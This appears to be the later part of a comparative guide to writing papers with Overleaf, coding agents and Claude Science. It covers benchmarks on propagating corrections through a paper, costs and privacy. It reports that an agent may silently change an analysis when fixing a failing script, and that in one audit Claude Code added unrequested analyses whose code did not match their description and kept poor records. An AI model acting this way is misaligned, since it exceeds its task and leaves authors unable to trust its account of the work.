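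**With Overleaf**, the co-author reruns the analysis on her own computer and uploads the new figure. She can give the assistant the new averages and ask it to update the table and the text. If changes are tracked, her supervisor can see the old and new wording in a browser and reject a change. But Overleaf doesn't link the figure to the data behind it. If she uploads the new figure under a different file name and forgets to change the command that loads it, the paper will compile with the old figure next to the new table.

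**With a coding agent**, she puts the corrected file in the project folder and types something like "I have corrected heights.csv. Rerun plot.py, then update the figure, the table and every sentence that depends on these data, including sentences without numbers. Change nothing else." The agent can do all of this and compile the paper. Git then shows every changed line of text, but it doesn't usefully compare images, so someone has to open the old and new figures.

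The agent can also make mistakes that an assistant limited to the text can't. If `plot.py` fails, the agent may fix it in a way that changes the analysis, for example by leaving out plants with a missing measurement. Co-authors therefore have to read the changes to both the script and the paper, but those who don't use Git may see only a new PDF.

**In Claude Science**, the agent can take the same steps and save the new figure with its code. A co-author who doubts the 21.0 can look up how the agent calculated it, and the reviewing agent may notice if the figure and the code disagree. But if the co-author deleted the wrong 20 rows, the paper's numbers will be wrong even with a complete record of how they were calculated. The group also still has to move the text to wherever the others are writing.

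| Step | Overleaf | Coding agent | Claude Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the averages | A person, outside Overleaf | Agent | Agent |
| Redraw the figure | A person uploads it | Agent | Agent, which saves the code with it |
| Update the table and two numbers | A person or the assistant | Agent | Agent |
| Reconsider "markedly" | The authors | The authors, if the agent or a reader notices it | The authors, if an agent or a reader notices it |
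| Review the changes | Any co-author, in the browser | Co-authors who can read a Git comparison | The person using the app, then the others after a transfer |

### How well models carry a correction through a paper

*EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests almost exactly this problem. Kruthof generated synthetic machine-learning papers in which he knew which sentences depended on which facts, then changed one fact and asked a model to revise the paper. In one case, a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, so the model also needs to change the descriptions "neither tiny nor sprawling" and "a few hundred items".

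The best system, Claude Opus, correctly updated all 1,239 sentences that repeated the old number, but only 70.5% of the hard cases, which described the fact in other words. The weakest of the five systems fixed 14.8% of the hard cases. So the first sentence about the plants is easy and the third is hard. The second is in between, because the model has to calculate a new difference, which these number tests didn't require.

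Claude Opus did worse when asked to write a plan before editing, getting only 55.5% of the hard cases correct. Kruthof suggests that the plan may have missed some sentences or made the model too cautious, but he didn't test either explanation. Letting the model edit first and then asking a fresh chat to list every claim that depends on the changed data may work better. Kruthof proposes testing systems that check before revising, but there are no results yet.

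The benchmark may underestimate today's tools, since the models had no chance to check their work and stronger ones have come out since May. The scoring was also slightly strict, and counting some correct deletions would raise the best result to 74.4%. Still, the problem is common in real papers. Kruthof used a model to classify the text of 199 recent language-technology papers and found that 74 contained claims, such as "large-scale", that depended on a particular number. *PaperJury* (2026), which presents a system for finding and repairing weak claims, gives another example, in which two passages look fine separately but conflict. A table presents a result as the best on a benchmark, while a breakdown three pages later shows a higher score for a competing method.

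### Do agents edit more reliably than assistants?

In a study of long series of edits, Laban and colleagues found that four models did worse on average when they had simple tools for reading and writing files and running code. After 20 edits, their average score was six percentage points lower with the tools than without them. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. This is surprising because an agent can search files, run code and change individual lines, so it should damage a document less than a model that rewrites the whole text.

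The models used 8 to 12 tool calls per task and processed two to five times as much input, which may have distracted them. They also often rewrote whole files when they could have made targeted changes. But Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* warns against treating this basic setup as representative of commercial agents, which have better tools and checks. The result is therefore poor evidence against Codex or Claude Code, but it does show that giving a model tools doesn't automatically make its edits safer.

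In the same study, Python was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models (17 of 19) preserved the documents almost perfectly. This suggests having a coding agent maintain a script that produces the numbers, so that no model has to copy them into the paper.

The most useful evidence for a whole paper is an audit by Straus and Hall (2026), *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?* Hall had Claude Code reproduce a study of voting by mail and extend it with elections from 2020 to 2024, which took less than an hour. Straus then collected the new data himself and compared the results.

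Claude Code reproduced the original estimates exactly and found the right date for 29 of the 30 California counties that had adopted a new voting system. It missed the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington, but this made little difference. In the main test, Claude Code estimated that voting by mail raised the Democratic vote share by 0.3 percentage points, compared with the 0.4 Straus got with the fuller data.

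A choice of definition had a larger effect. From 2020, California mailed every voter a ballot, whether or not their county had adopted the new system. When Straus counted all of those voters, the estimate rose to 0.9 points. Claude Code had followed the original study's definition, which no longer matched practice in California. An expert could notice the mismatch, but rerunning the old code on new data wouldn't reveal it.

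Straus and Hall were impressed by the extension but much less so by the analyses Claude Code added on its own. According to the paper, one of these covered only counties that eventually adopted the system, but the code included extensive steps to add others. Claude Code also kept poor records of how it collected the data. Claude Science's saved history and reviewing agent are supposed to prevent these faults, though an independent audit would have to show that they do. The models have also improved a lot since January, so agents probably make fewer such mistakes now.

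Other research systems limit what the model may change. *APRES* (2026) has an agent rewrite papers but keeps it away from the tables of results. In one test from *Science or Slop?* (2026), a benchmark of AI-revised papers, the instructions include "do not change reported numbers" and tell the model to narrow a claim if evidence is missing. These limits suit prose edits, but they would block the correction to the plant paper, so the request has to state which numbers may change.

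### Combining Overleaf with a folder

A group can use more than one of these designs. The co-authors can write in Overleaf while one person keeps the data and scripts in a folder and uses an agent there.

showyourwork!'s *Overleaf integration* has a good rule for this. showyourwork! is free software that rebuilds a paper's figures from its code. It sends figures only to Overleaf and fetches text only from Overleaf, so nobody edits the same file in two places. If someone changes the text in the folder anyway, the build stops to avoid overwriting their work.

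The script can also write the numbers that appear in the text. For the plant paper, it would save these two lines in a file called `numbers.tex`:

```latex
\newcommand{\nplants}{120}
\newcommand{\heightdiff}{1.0}
```

The authors load this file near the top of the paper with `\input{numbers}`, and use the commands wherever they need the numbers:

```latex
We measured \nplants{} plants. Plants under red light were
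\heightdiff~cm taller on average.
```

After the next correction, someone reruns the script, uploads the new `numbers.tex` and compiles. Both sentences then show the new number without anyone editing them, though the authors still have to decide whether "markedly" fits it. The script can write the table in the same way.

An agent can also edit the Overleaf text directly. *Overleaf MCP Server*, a small add-on by an outside developer, lets Claude list, read and edit the files in an Overleaf project. It sends each change through Git, and Overleaf compiles the paper. It doesn't support live co-editing, so co-authors should stop typing while Claude works. With Overleaf's GitHub link, co-authors don't need to use GitHub, but someone has to sync the Overleaf and GitHub copies by hand, as the workflow guide *Overleaf* explains.

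A more cautious option is to let AI comment but not edit. *PaperMentor* (2026) describes an open-source tool that leaves feedback as ordinary Overleaf comments, and the authors decide what to do with them. Fourteen AI researchers assessed the tool's comments on 80 papers. The tool wouldn't save the co-author much typing, but it would be a good way to look for sentences like the third one.

*Bibby AI* (2026) argues against such combinations. Its author, who founded a competing LaTeX editor and has a product to sell, thinks the editor, compiler, references and agents should form one system because keeping two copies in sync is difficult with add-ons. He is right about the copies, which is why showyourwork! lets each kind of file move in only one direction. In his design, the system compiles each structural edit before the user sees it, which would catch a broken table but not one that still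 contains the old averages.

### What it costs a group of five

One person's Overleaf subscription can cover a whole group, because the limit on collaborators depends on the project owner's plan. With a Standard plan, the owner can invite the other four, and all of them get tracked changes and the full history on that paper. Presumably each of the four keeps the free plan's five AI uses a day.

In August, Anthropic started an offer for academic and nonprofit labs with an initial 10,000 places. For one year, labs get standard seats for free and can buy premium seats, which have five times the usage limit, for $15 a month. The head of the lab has to apply. According to Torres, the plan includes Claude Code and Claude Science.

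| Setup for five academics | Cost for one year |
|---|---|
| One Overleaf Standard plan, four invited co-authors | $199 |
| Five Overleaf Standard plans | $995, or about $896 with the 10% group discount |
| Five Overleaf Pro plans | $1,995, or about $1,796 with the discount |
| Five standard Claude seats | $0 |
| Five premium Claude seats | $900 |
| One Overleaf Standard plan and five standard Claude seats | $199 |

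If one of the five is a student, she can own the project on a Student plan for $98. A group that needs Overleaf for only three months can pay $25 a month for a Standard plan, or $75 in total.

OpenAI's free ChatGPT programme for academics would have covered all five under its original terms, but the November round covers only three people per application. Researchers who work for companies don't qualify for either provider's academic offer and have to pay the ordinary price.

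These sums are small compared with the cost of people's time. If an hour of a researcher's work costs $40, five people who each spend an hour learning Git use $200 of time, about the price of a year of Overleaf Standard. Saving money is therefore a poor reason to move a reluctant group to a folder and a coding agent. The free Claude seats last only a year, so a lab that comes to depend on them should find out what they will cost afterwards.

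### Privacy, skill and dependence on a vendor

| | Overleaf | Coding agent | Claude Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live co-editing | Yes | Needs a separate editor | Not an advertised feature |
| Version control | Tracked changes and full history on paid plans, with Git | Git, if someone sets it up | A saved history for every result |
| Reproducing a figure | Only if the authors keep the code and data | Yes, if they are in the folder | Yes, with the code and environment |
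| Where the files are | Overleaf's servers, or the organisation's own | Usually the user's computer | The lab's own machines |
| Skill needed | Basic LaTeX | LaTeX, Git and some programming | Enough knowledge to judge the analysis |
| Yearly cost for five academics | From $199 | From $0 | From $0 |
| If the vendor withdraws | Export the paper and find another editor | Keep the folder and change agents | Keep the files, but rebuild the workflow |

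Keeping files on a lab's own machines is better for privacy than uploading everything, but some of their contents can still leave those machines. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*, raw datasets stay where the lab puts them, while Anthropic processes and stores whatever goes into the prompts. If the agent reads ten rows of a patient file to find out why a script failed, those rows may be included in a prompt. The same is true of a coding agent that uses a cloud model. Overleaf promises not to train AI on users' text without their explicit consent, whereas Prism's users had to opt out of training.

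Depending on a vendor is a risk with all three designs. In March, Harvard Library warned on its *Overleaf* page that the university's subscription ran only until May 31 and that Harvard and Overleaf were still discussing a renewal. If a subscription like this lapses, researchers can lose paid features even when the product is doing well.

An independent editor can also lose access to the models it relies on. Less than a year after supporters compared Prism to Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. It proposed November 12 as the date and said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms.

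Vendors also decide which models scientists may use. In August, Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry could still use only its Opus models, because its stronger Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development to prevent misuse. So a biologist may get less help from Claude Science than its general test scores suggest.

A plain folder of LaTeX files, a BibTeX file, data and scripts offers the best protection against all this, because it works with any agent or without one. An author can switch from Claude Code to Codex and keep using the same folder, though she may have to rewrite her saved instructions.

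### What Prism's move to Codex shows

OpenAI's decision to move Prism's team to Codex in April shows which product the company wanted to build on, though it might have seemed to show that DominikPeters had won the argument. OpenAI later opened Rosalind Workbench inside Codex, which fits with that decision.

But a design that suits OpenAI isn't necessarily better for authors. OpenAI was cutting back on separate products at the time, and it has not published figures showing that people wrote better papers, or wrote them faster, with Codex than with Prism. Overleaf has the same basic design as Prism, reports more than 30 million users and is still adding AI features. It shows no sign of trouble, which suggests that the editor design isn't obsolete.

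Codex also replaces only the AI half of Prism. For a group that used Prism mainly to write together, Overleaf is the closer replacement.

### Which one to choose

Someone who writes alone and is comfortable with a terminal should use a coding agent and Git. The agent can work on everything in the project, and the folder will still be usable if any particular product is discontinued.

Overleaf is the better choice for a group if even one active co-author doesn't use Git. One Standard subscription is usually enough. Members who like agents can still use them for the analysis and upload the results.

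If a paper's figures and numbers come from data that may change, the best setup is Overleaf for the text and a folder for everything else, including a script that writes the paper's numbers. Setting this up takes perhaps an afternoon. That is hardly worthwhile for a paper with one table, but it soon saves time when referees ask for a new analysis.

A biology lab that already does most of its analysis on a computer should first try Claude Science or Rosalind Workbench on a result it has checked by hand. If the workspace reproduces that result, the lab can use the saved history to review new ones and then move the finished figures to Overleaf. The lab shouldn't rely on the reviewing agent alone, because no independent test shows how many errors the agent misses.

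Students should first ask whether their university pays for Overleaf. If it doesn't, the free plan has room for a student and one supervisor, but a thesis with many figures may exceed its compile time limit. The Student plan raises that limit for $98 a year.

Researchers with confidential data should decide where to keep it before choosing a writing tool. The safest arrangement is to keep the data on an approved machine, have an agent write the analysis script using invented data, and run the script on the real data without the agent. Only the summary results then go into the paper. If the text itself is confidential, an organisation can host Overleaf on its own servers and turn off the AI.
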